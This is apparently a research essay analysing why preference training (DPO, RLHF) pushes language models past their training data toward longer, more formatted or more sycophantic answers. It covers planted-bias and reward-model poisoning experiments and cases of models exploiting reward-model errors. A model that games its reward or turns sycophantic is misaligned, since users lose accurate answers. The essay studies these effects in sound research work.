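A model can't use bullets in more than 100% of its answers, but length has no such ceiling. Suppose that the amount of some feature, $f$, follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) across the reference model's responses, with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. Suppose also that the score is a straight line, $r = wf$, so that each extra unit of the feature adds $w$ points. Multiplying the bell curve by $e^{wf/\beta}$ gives

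$$e^{-(f-\mu)^2/2s^2}\; e^{wf/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(f-\mu-ws^2/\beta)^2/2s^2}$$

This is the same bell curve with its center moved up by $ws^2/\beta$.

The feature gap depends on the same quantities. Let the reference model write both responses, and let $d$ be the amount in the first minus the amount in the second. The variance of $d$ is $2s^2$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeler picks the first response with probability $\sigma(wd)$, in which case the chosen response has $d$ more of the feature than the rejected one. Otherwise it has $d$ less. The average difference is

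$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[d\,(2\sigma(wd)-1)\big] \approx \tfrac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[d^2] = ws^2$$

The approximation holds when labelers have only a weak preference for the feature, so that $wd$ is usually small.

So the trained model's average lies $\text{gap}/\beta$ above the reference model's. The chosen responses average only half a gap above it, because the chosen and rejected responses together are ordinary output from the reference model. The model therefore overshoots whenever $\beta$ is below 2. At $\beta = 0.1$, it moves ten gaps and ends nine and a half gaps past the chosen responses.

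A beta of 2 is the dividing line because picking the better of two responses already mildly reweights the reference model's outputs. For weak preferences, the chosen responses are distributed roughly as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/2}$, like the output of a model trained at a beta of 2. Training at a smaller beta applies the same preference more strongly than the labelers' choices did.

Training can shift a feature even if labelers don't care about it. Suppose they care only about accuracy, and accurate answers tend to be longer. The chosen responses will then be longer on average, and if accuracy and length both follow bell curves, length will still move by the gap in length divided by beta. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more general result of this kind, which relates the change in any behavior to its covariance with the exponentiated score.

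Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N, by contrast, depends on how a response ranks among the candidates, not on the size of its score. If the score depended only on length, the best of 16 responses would on average be 1.8 standard deviations longer than the mean, however slight the preference. But every response would still be one that the reference model had written, and the increase slows as N grows, so the best of 100 would on average be only 2.5 standard deviations longer than the mean.

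### An estimate in tokens

Park and colleagues give the figures needed to try this on real data. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, a dataset of short summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen summaries average 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2, a gap of 2.7. If we use the midpoint, 36.55, in place of the reference model's average length, the predicted length is $36.55 + 2.7/\beta$. The second column below shows this prediction for the three values of beta they used.

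| Beta | Bell curve, straight-line score | Skewed lengths, straight-line score | Bell curve, score highest at 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 | 43 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 64 | 140 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 91 | no finite average | 47 |

These are rough estimates, and the other two columns show how much they depend on the assumptions. The approximation for the gap assumes a weak preference, which makes it off by only about 2% here. Lengths have a standard deviation of about 14 tokens, which implies a $w$ of about 0.014 per token, so a summary 20 tokens longer than its rival would win only 57% of the time.

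The assumption of a bell curve matters much more. At a beta of 0.05, the predicted average is four standard deviations above the reference model's, so the estimate depends on responses that the reference model almost never writes. The third column replaces the bell curve with a gamma distribution with the same mean and spread but a longer right tail. The real lengths are also skewed to the right, since their medians, 36 and 34 tokens, are a little below the means. At a beta of 0.1, the estimate more than doubles. At 0.05, the exponential factor grows faster than the tail shrinks, and the average has no limit. In practice something else would limit the length, such as the cap of 512 tokens that Park and colleagues set on the model's answers.

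The last column replaces the straight line with the assumption that labelers' scores peak at summaries of 50 tokens and fall off on both sides, with the strength of the preference set to give the same gap of 2.7 tokens. The model still goes well past the chosen responses, but it approaches the 50 tokens that labelers like best without passing it. A dataset's average lengths can't distinguish this case from the straight line, although at a beta of 0.05 the prediction is 47 tokens here and 91 with the straight line. Distinguishing them takes a model that captures how the preference changes with length.

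The arithmetic also depends on the reference model having generated the pairs. Park and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on TL;DR, so its average length before DPO may not have been midway between the chosen and rejected averages. When the model that generated the pairs isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training the reference model on the chosen responses. That model starts at the chosen average, so any increase from there is overshoot, whatever the beta.

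Finally, the formula describes the end of training for a model that can set the probability of every response freely. Real training may stop well before that. Park and colleagues did find longer answers at smaller betas, as the formula predicts, but another of their runs fits it badly. They tried a version of DPO that subtracts a penalty for each token from the score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

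$|y|$ is the length in tokens and $\alpha$ is the penalty per token. For the summaries, $\alpha$ was 0.05, more than three times the labelers' implied preference for length. At the optimum, this model should write much shorter summaries than it did before preference training, but its summaries were slightly longer. Either training ended far from the optimum or the model learned a steeper preference for length than the averages imply.

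### Labels that always favor the feature

So far, labelers have sometimes picked the shorter response, which keeps $w$ finite. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider the case where labelers always prefer one response to another. The Bradley-Terry model can match that preference only with an infinite difference in score. With an infinite difference, the formula for the optimum gives the rejected response a probability of zero at any beta, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer restrains the trained model.

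Labels can be unanimous even when the underlying preference is not. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labelers will all pick it about half the time, and most preference datasets have far too few labels per pair to detect the other 20%. Synthetic pairs can be unanimous by design, for instance when a developer edits every chosen response to be longer than the rejected one.

Suppose a linear model is trained with the logistic loss, the same loss that reward models use. If some combination of features separates every chosen example from every rejected one, no finite weights minimize the loss. The weights therefore keep growing throughout training, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

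The table below shows a single weight trained from zero with a learning rate of 0.1. Every chosen response has more of the feature than the rejected response it is paired with, by 1 unit in one dataset and half a unit in the other.

| Training steps | Weight, pairs 1 unit apart | Loss, pairs 1 unit apart | Weight, pairs half a unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 1.9 |
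| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 11.0 |

The weight is 4.6 after 1,000 steps, and another 9,000 steps raise it by 50%, even though the loss makes training look finished by step 1,000. Where the model ends up therefore depends on how long it trains and at what learning rate, not just on the data.

Soudry and colleagues' proof covers linear models, and language models are not linear. But language models have so many parameters that they can often separate all the pairs in a training set, even if labelers disagree about the features that people care about. The practical protection is to stop training early. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, RLHF has some further protection because developers regularize their reward models, which then underfit and assign finite scores even to unanimous pairs. DPO lacks this protection because it skips the reward model.

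The same paper proposes a different loss, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses and penalizes the model for exceeding it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference methods, describes this target as regularization that DPO lacks. The target gives training a stopping point, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will show the same amount of the feature as the chosen responses.

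### From Spence's pigeons to language models

No published work appears to apply the term "peak shift" to language models. The closest idea comes from delta learning, which pairs a larger model's responses with a smaller model's. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference between two responses shows a model how to improve, and that a strong model can use it to surpass the quality of the better response. They prove a version for logistic regression, in which a student model learns to prefer the labels of one weak teacher to those of an even weaker one. Although each teacher's labels may be misleading on their own, the difference between them still indicates the right direction, and the student improves with high probability.

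Geng and colleagues are interested in quality, where going further is good. The same reasoning applies to length or flattery, and there it looks a lot like peak shift. The chosen response corresponds to S+, the rejected response to S−, and the feature to the wavelength of the light. The comparison holds in some respects and fails in others:

| | Animal in Spence's model | Reward model with a straight-line score | Language model trained on that score |
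|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Responds to stimuli it is shown | Scores responses it is given | Writes its own responses |
| Direction of the shift | Away from S− | Away from the rejected responses | Away from the rejected responses |
| Past the positive example | Response peaks, then falls | Score keeps rising | Output is most concentrated around a new average |
| Size of the shift | Usually less than one width of the gradient | No peak, so no limit | The gap divided by beta |

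Spence's gradient falls on the far side of S+ because excitation fades with distance from S+, whereas a straight-line score keeps rising. The reference model rarely writes very long answers, which limits how far training shifts the language model. In the summary example, the shift at a beta of 0.1 is 27 tokens, or about two standard deviations, twice the usual limit in Spence's model.

The straight line more closely matches Ghirlanda and Enquist's account of loudness and brightness, in which the response keeps rising past S+. A simple linear reward model learns the same formula in its first training step. If the weights start at zero, this step makes them proportional to the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Along the line from the rejected response through the chosen one, the score then rises in proportion to the squared distance between the two, as in their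 equation.

Animals sometimes behave this way with size too. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats that had learned that a black panel 50 centimeters wide signaled a reward responded more strongly to a panel 100 centimeters wide.

Only experiments can show whether a neural network's score is closer to the straight line or to Spence's curve, and the answer may vary by feature. Park and colleagues found that length explained almost none of the variance in implicit reward on the dataset's responses, but 30% to 46% on answers the trained model wrote. This is evidence against a single straight line, but it is not conclusive, because the model's own answers varied much more in length, and a feature that varies more explains more of the variance even if its slope stays the same. Comparing the slopes inside and outside the range of the data would be a better test.

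The comparison also fails because a language model produces its own stimuli. Hanson's pigeons could peck harder at a 540-nanometer light, but they couldn't make it greener. A reward model is similarly limited to scoring the responses it receives, so an experimenter can test it for peak shift as Hanson did, with a graded series from too little of a feature to far too much. A language model turns a preference for exaggerated responses into more exaggerated responses. In RLHF, the reward model then scores those responses, so a small error in its scores for responses more exaggerated than the chosen ones can have a large effect on what the language model writes.

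### Other explanations for the same drift

A model that writes longer or more flattering answers after preference training may be reproducing what labelers like rather than extrapolating from the contrast. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that responses matching the user's views are more likely to win comparisons. Shapira and colleagues trace increased sycophancy to this kind of bias, and they argue that optimization can amplify a bias in the score but can't create one.

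Biased labels explain the direction of the drift well but its size less well, since a slight bias can accompany a large change in the model. The two accounts are compatible, because the formula for the optimum takes the labelers' bias as its input. To tell them apart, one could show labelers the trained model's responses next to the original chosen ones. If they prefer the model's responses, their taste may be enough to explain the drift, but if they prefer the chosen ones, the model has gone further than they wanted.

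Another explanation is that the language model exploits errors in the reward model. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score climbs throughout training while true quality rises and then declines. In the best-known study, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a large reward model stood in for human judgment and labeled the data for smaller reward models. Optimizing against the smaller models eventually lowered the large model's score, but the decline came later and was more gradual when the smaller models were closer to it in size.

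A reward model can err by extrapolating a straight line, so that its score keeps rising at lengths that labelers never judged. Its other errors need not lie in the direction of the feature gap. Lambert's examples include the repetition of rare tokens, such as an answer that just repeats the word "Javascript".

An experiment that Lambert attributes to Anthropic suggests a way to tell the difference. The company split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a language model against one of them and scored it with both. If the drift came from accidental errors in one reward model, the other should not reward it. If it came from the feature gap, both should, because both halves of the data have about the same gap. (An error common to both models, such as one inherited from the same starting model, would also fool both.)

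The third alternative is likelihood displacement, which can occur even when the margin between chosen and rejected responses is wide. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO runs, in which whether the chosen responses had gained probability was a better guide to which version to keep than the margin or the accuracy.

Displacement by itself leaves open which responses gain the lost probability. Extrapolation predicts that exaggerated ones do, and it predicts displacement as well. In the bell-curve example, the log-probability of the average chosen response changes by

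$$\frac{w^2s^2}{2\beta}\left(1-\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

This is negative whenever beta is below 1. In the summary example at a beta of 0.1, a typical chosen summary ends up about one-sixth as likely as before, and a typical rejected one about one-eighth. Both lose probability to longer summaries. So a fall in the probability of the chosen responses is not evidence against extrapolation, and researchers have to look at which responses became more likely.

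### Predictions to test

The simplest test of whether the contrast is responsible is to remove the rejected responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone should move a model toward their average and no further, just as pigeons trained with S+ alone responded most at S+. If the fine-tuned model drifts as far as one trained on pairs, the contrast isn't responsible. A second test is to run DPO on pairs that don't differ in the feature. For example, if length still increases after training on pairs of equal length, either something else in the pairs correlates with length or the method itself favors long answers.

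Swapping the chosen and rejected labels should reverse the drift, so the swap is a good test of whether preference training makes answers longer regardless of the data. The reversed drift need not be the same size. For the summaries at a beta of 0.1, the calculation with skewed lengths predicts a rise from 37 tokens to 140 with the original labels but a fall to only about 21 with the labels swapped, because a summary has far more room to get longer than to get shorter.

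Putting rejected responses on both sides of the chosen ones should remove the drift. Suppose the chosen responses are of medium length, half of the rejected ones are shorter, and the other half are longer by the same amount. The length differences cancel, so a linear score learns a weight of zero on length. A score that can curve should learn to favor medium responses and pull the model toward them. Spence's theory predicts the same, and *When time matters* points out that the rule-based explanation of human peak shift does too, since no rule such as "longer is better" fits the training. If the experimenter assigns the labels, biased labeling can't produce drift here, but errors in the reward model still could, because they can lie in any direction.

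If the labels always favor the feature, pairs whose chosen and rejected responses are closer together need a larger weight to produce the same margin. For a margin of 3, the weight has to be 3 when the responses are 1 unit apart and 6 when they are half a unit apart. So closer pairs should cause more drift if the experimenter trains every model to the same margin. In the first training steps, they should cause less drift because each step changes the weight in proportion to the distance. In the table of weights above, closer pairs give a smaller weight after 100 steps and a larger one after 1,000.

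An experiment that compares close and distant pairs at a single point in training could therefore find either result. The prediction also depends on consistent labels. If labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model, they disagree more often about close pairs, and this disagreement exactly offsets the smaller distance. With enough data and training, close and distant pairs would then lead to the same weight and drift.

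## Training experiments with a planted difference between the pairs

In ordinary preference data, chosen and rejected responses differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference a model learned from. An experimenter who builds the pairs can choose the difference. Geng and colleagues did this while testing delta learning, the idea that a model can improve by learning the difference between two weak responses. In their simplest test, they treated the response with more bold section headings as the better one.

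### Three bold sections over two

The experiment used prompts from a fine-tuning dataset, with an added request for bolded sections. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote the responses under a stricter instruction to include an exact number of sections, and a script checked the count. The same model then trained on 16,384 of these examples. Before training, it averaged 5.9 bolded sections.

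| Training method | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | none | 2.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | none | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | none | 24.6 |

A model trained to prefer three sections to two ended up writing 81, but the count includes each separately bolded word, so these were not sections in the usual sense. In one example from the paper, an answer to a graph theory problem went from 5 bold sections to 89. The new answer starts by bolding short phrases, and a few lines later nearly every word is bolded separately.

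These results match several predictions from the mathematics. When the chosen and rejected responses both had three bold sections, the average barely moved, so whether DPO adds bold text depends on the data. Swapping the labels made the average fall instead of rise, but by much less, because a count can't go below zero. The swapped run also overshot in the strict sense, because the model finished at an average of 1.1 sections when the chosen responses had two and the rejected ones had three.

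In the run where the chosen responses had three sections and the rejected ones had two, the model already wrote more than three sections before training. Preference training still raised the number, while imitating the same chosen responses lowered it from 5.9 to 4.4.

Fine-tuning on responses with nine sections fits the theory badly, because the model went well past nine without seeing any rejected responses. A few extreme answers might explain this. If 85% of the answers had nine sections and the other 15% had 113 bold words each, the average would be 24.6. This explanation is a guess, since the paper reports only averages, but the result does show that imitation can overshoot too.

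### Why 81 is unlike an animal's peak shift

In Hanson's pigeons, an S− 10 nanometers from S+ moved the peak response 10 nanometers past S+. The planted responses differed by one section, but the model moved 75 sections from where it started. Spence's subtraction can't produce a shift that large. The result looks more like the response to loudness, which increases with volume until the receptors reach their limit, except that here the limit is the number of words in the answer.

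The labels help explain the size of the effect. Every chosen response had exactly one more section than the rejected one, and with labels this consistent, the result depends on how long training lasts. Geng and colleagues trained for one pass through the data in batches of 32, or 512 steps. The average might have been different after 200 or 2,000 steps.

The training settings also allowed a lot of movement. Geng and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the length of the response:

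$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

They tried betas of 5 and 10, which are not on the same scale as the usual 0.1. For a 400-token response, a beta of 5 in this formula is equivalent to 0.0125 in ordinary DPO, and a beta of 10 to 0.025. So the penalty for moving away from the reference model was probably weaker than usual.

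They also tried several learning rates and kept the settings that did best on a validation set, without saying what "best" meant. If "best" meant the highest number of bold sections, 81 is the most extreme of several runs. Selection alone is unlikely to explain the effect, though, because the control with three sections on both sides went through the same search and stayed at 6.1.

Finally, a language model generates each token based on the text so far, so a run of bold words in an answer makes another bold word more likely. The example in the paper looks like this kind of feedback, since the bolding gets denser as the answer goes on.

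### When going further is the aim

Geng and colleagues were interested in quality and used bold text only as a demonstration. In a more realistic test, they removed from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, every response written by a model rated about as high as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or higher. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on the remaining pairs raised its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0. Fine-tuning it on the chosen responses instead lowered the average to 54.0.

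In another experiment, a larger Llama model was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller one. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas training with the labels swapped lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2. The changes are small, but none of the chosen responses was better than what the model could already write.

Their largest gains came from training an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A selection of the scores shows where it passed the model that wrote the chosen responses:

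| Benchmark | Rejected model | Chosen model | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 41.6 | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 66.2 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.7 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.5 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 44.2 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged chat answers) | 7.2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
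| Average of 11 benchmarks | 45.8 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 |

The student's average ended almost six points above the chosen model's, and slightly above the 63.0 that Tülu 3's own, much more expensive preference data produced. Geng and colleagues kept the best of five random seeds, so this somewhat overstates the typical result. The results varied widely by benchmark. In competition math, the student gained 11 points but still finished 20 behind the chosen model. In knowledge and truthfulness, it finished at about the chosen model's level. In arithmetic and on AlpacaEval 2, it started behind and finished clearly ahead. The largest overshoot was on AlpacaEval 2, where the student doubled the chosen model's score. This is the only benchmark in the table scored by another model's preferences, which makes it the closest to a test of taste.

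Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, to test how the size of the difference matters. GPT-4o graded the responses from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew, up to about 0.55, but wider gaps brought no further gain. A likely reason is that better answers require abilities the student may lack, whereas any model can bold another word.

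Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. All three models are much stronger than the student. The probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good behavior. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model lowered a stronger student's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

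### A theorem with a stopping point

Geng and colleagues prove a theorem for logistic regression in which each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. Because the better teacher's direction is closer to the correct one, this difference points partly toward the correct direction.

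The difference also includes the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's errors, so at first they do little harm. In the paper's example, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

The theorem shows only that the student improves if training stops in time. Its simplified loss keeps pushing the student in the same direction with the same strength, so the student's original direction matters less and less. For typical teachers in the example, a geometric calculation shows the student's accuracy peaking at about 80.2% and then declining toward 57%, which is worse than either teacher. So even when more of the intended feature is always better, following the pairs' direction too far lowers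 accuracy because that direction is only roughly right.

### Differences that nobody meant to plant

Developers of open models quickly adopted the method. *Olmo 3* used Qwen3 32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones, much as Hugging Face had done for SmolLM3. Olmo's developers also applied the idea to pairs selected by a judge model. According to the RLHF Book slides *from research to practice*, they made sure the candidates included responses from weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one.

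Bold sections are a single feature, but two models differ in much more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well one feature alone predicts which response is the chosen one. If the chosen model shows the feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, the accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

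If the model that writes the chosen responses uses bullets in 80% of its answers and the model that writes the rejected ones uses them in 40%, then bullets alone identify the chosen response 70% of the time. Collecting more data from the same two models does not change this. When many models supply the responses, their habits partly cancel out.

The accidental differences can be large. When Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters across all pairs. In a dataset that used many models and a judge, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs. Chosen responses can also be shorter on average. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset they averaged 709 tokens, against 777 for the rejected ones, perhaps because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit.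 Formatting can also differ enough to identify the chosen response. For one pair of OLMo 2 models with little difference in length, a simple classifier using only formatting ranked chosen responses above rejected ones 83% of the time on arithmetic problems.

Curci and colleagues attribute poor results to these shortcuts. The judged dataset raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while datasets from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Geng and colleagues, in contrast, found that their pairs worked as well as judged data for two larger models. The two teams used different generators and students, and Geng and colleagues searched more settings, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Mixing responses from nine generators, still without a judge, helped three of the four students that Curci and colleagues tried. They measured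 benchmark scores and training statistics, which don't show whether the students' formatting went beyond that of the chosen responses.

Sometimes most of the effect of training comes from something other than the planted difference. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes DPO on pairs of math solutions with every combination of right and wrong answers. The student started at about 71.1% and finished between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. Reversing the labels had reversed the effect in the experiment with bold sections, but it did not do so here, so most of the gain must have come from something other than correct answers.

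By contrast, the Olmo 3 pairs do pass the swap test for sycophancy, though nobody planted a difference in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues found that the model abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before preference training, 35% after training with the original labels, and 0.6% after training with swapped labels. These results tie the change to the contrast between the two Qwen models, but don't identify which of their many differences caused it.

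### A few hundred biased pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) planted a difference in a small part of a dataset and followed it through RLHF. They deleted every example containing bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs, then added pairs whose responses differed only in that the chosen one had the formatting. For each kind of formatting, the added pairs made up 0.14% to 1.4% of the data, or at most about a thousand pairs. One mixture contained both kinds.

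They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that also differed only in formatting. The table shows how often it scored the formatted version higher:

| Share of planted pairs | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Just 0.7% of the data was enough to make the reward model strongly favor bold text. Little in the data counteracted this preference, since the deletions had left no examples in which a plain response beat a formatted one. The test compares formatted responses with plain ones, so it doesn't show whether the reward model would score an answer with every word in bold even higher.

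Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model with both biases to train a language model that rarely used bold text. For ordinary DPO, they drew five responses to each prompt from the starting model and paired the best with the worst. For iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three rounds, and in each round they drew new responses from the current model and updated the reference model. They also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

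| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

These figures imply overshoot, though Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the chosen responses used bold text. Before rounding, the starting model used bold in 0.37% of its responses. If its rate was about the same on the training prompts, at most 1.85% of prompts had a bold response among the five samples, so at most 1.85% of the chosen responses were bold, even if a bold response was chosen every time one appeared. After ordinary DPO, the model used bold in 4.2% of its responses, more than twice that maximum.

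Iterative DPO went much further. The formula for the optimum suggests this is because updating the reference model after each round means the penalty no longer counts movement from earlier rounds. If every round reached its optimum with the same scores, three rounds would have the same effect as one round with a third of the beta. Ordinary DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12, and the first iterative round did about the same with a third of the prompts. Three rounds with that effect would have raised the rate of bold text to 86%, but it reached only 27%.

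Best-of-N had a milder effect. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a different Llama model that already used bold text in 42.8% of its answers. Choosing the response that the reward model scored highest out of 256 raised this to 51.9%, and lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Unless the model used bold text only on certain prompts, nearly every set of 256 must have contained a bold response, so a reward model that rewarded only bold text would have raised the rate to nearly 100%. The score must therefore have depended on many things besides the planted preference.

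The reward model with both biases was trained on 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, about 2% in total, which is more than the headline figure of "less than 1%". The planted pairs were also not the only cause of the drift. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on the model that already favored formatting, both bold text and lists increased even with the reward model that had no planted pairs. That reward model had shown almost no preference for lists in the paired test. Perhaps responses with lists were better organized or more complete, and scored higher for those reasons.

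### Planting a personality

Developers also plant traits on purpose. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes using DPO to shape an assistant's persona. A larger model writes the chosen responses under instructions that give it a name and a list of character traits, and it begins its private reasoning with a sentence about expressing those traits. Each persona uses about 6 million tokens of training data. If the trained model overshot the chosen responses, it would exaggerate the persona's traits.

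The recipe adds two penalties to the DPO loss. One keeps the model close to its reference at every token. The other, like supervised fine-tuning, penalizes the model for giving the chosen responses low probability, which supplies the target that DPO lacks. To check for overshoot, judges could rate how strongly each trait appears in responses from the teacher, the trained model, and a model trained without the penalties.

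A model can also learn a trait from pairs that don't visibly contain it. Blank and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026. The developer starts with an ordinary preference dataset and a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that describes the desired trait. For each pair, the developer uses a teacher model to calculate how much the prompt raises the log-probability of the chosen response, then subtracts the same quantity for the rejected response. The developer keeps the pairs with the largest difference, after adjusting for length. A student model trained on those pairs acts as if it had been given the prompt.

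When Blank and colleagues tried this with sycophancy, it worked on a general preference dataset but hardly at all on Olmo 3's delta learning pairs. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made the student less than three points more sycophantic than training on a random 25,000. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly through the whole dataset. If so, removing the worst examples would not prevent the drift.

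### From planted pairs to collected ones

A planted difference rules out biased labelers. In the bold-sections experiment, the experimenters assigned the labels, so a labeler's preference for bold text could not have caused the drift, and swapping the labels reversed it. This is strong evidence that the contrast itself can push a model far past the responses it trains on.

This result is weaker evidence about how far models go when trained on data labeled by people or judge models. Labels in that data conflict, and several features affect which response is preferred, so a response with more bold text may lose because it is wrong. A useful intermediate experiment would keep the same pairs of three-section and two-section responses but prefer the three-section response only 60% or 80% of the time. If the model reached an average of 81 sections because the labels were consistent, that average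 should drop sharply.

Still, small differences in collected data can have strong effects. Zhang and colleagues tested a public reward model whose training data had bold text in 2.4% of the chosen responses and 1.7% of the rejected ones. The model scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of their test pairs. They also list a public model from an earlier project that some of them had worked on. That project applied iterative DPO to the starting model that rarely used bold text, with a reward model trained on more preference data and no planted pairs. The resulting model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, compared with 26.9% after iterative DPO from the same starting model with the planted biases.

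## Where probability goes during training, and objectives that limit the drift

Counting bold words shows only how far a model has moved by the end of training. To see how it got there, researchers track the probabilities it gives the chosen and rejected responses during training. Often both fall, an effect called likelihood displacement, and other responses gain probability. The model is overshooting if those responses have more of the feature that distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, but if they differ in some other way, it has moved away from the training data without overshooting.

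### Three possible answers

Suppose a model can give a short, medium or long answer to a prompt, with lengths of 1, 2 and 3. The only training pair prefers the medium answer to the short one. Suppose also that training can change the model only through a single length setting. Raising it by 1 multiplies the odds of each answer against the next shorter one by 2.7. With a beta of 0.1, the results are:

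| Length setting | Short (rejected) | Medium (chosen) | Long (not in the data) | Average length | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 1.80 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 11% | 61% | 28% | 2.16 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3% | 43% | 54% | 2.51 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 23% | 77% | 2.76 | 0.55 |

The medium answer's probability rises slightly at first, to a peak of 63%, and then falls. The loss keeps improving because the short answer's probability falls faster. The long answer ends up with most of the probability, although it does not appear in the loss.

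This model overshoots because the third answer happens to be longer. If the third answer were in the wrong language instead, and the same setting favored it, every probability and loss in the table would be the same.

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rise and fall in a small Qwen model. The probability of the chosen responses rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout.

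### When the chosen response loses probability

If a model could adjust each response separately, a training step on one pair would always make the chosen response more likely. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so making the rejected response less likely can drag the chosen one down too. Jian and colleagues derive the change in the chosen response's probability after one small step:

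$$\Delta\pi(y_c) \;\propto\; \pi(y_c)\,\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - g_c\cdot g_r\big)$$

Here $g_c$ and $g_r$ are gradients, the directions that move the parameters toward making the chosen and rejected responses more likely. The first term is the effect of raising the chosen response, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected one. If the gradients are equally long, the side effect can't be larger than the first term. If $g_c$ has length 1 and $g_r$ has length 2 and points 45 degrees away from it, the bracket is 1 − 1.41, and the chosen response loses probability.

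Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a measure of the same form that is easier to compute. A network represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. They add up the hidden embeddings over all the tokens of each response, which gives one vector for the chosen response, $h_c$, and one for the rejected response, $h_r$. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

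$$\text{CHES} = h_c\cdot h_r - \lVert h_c\rVert^2$$

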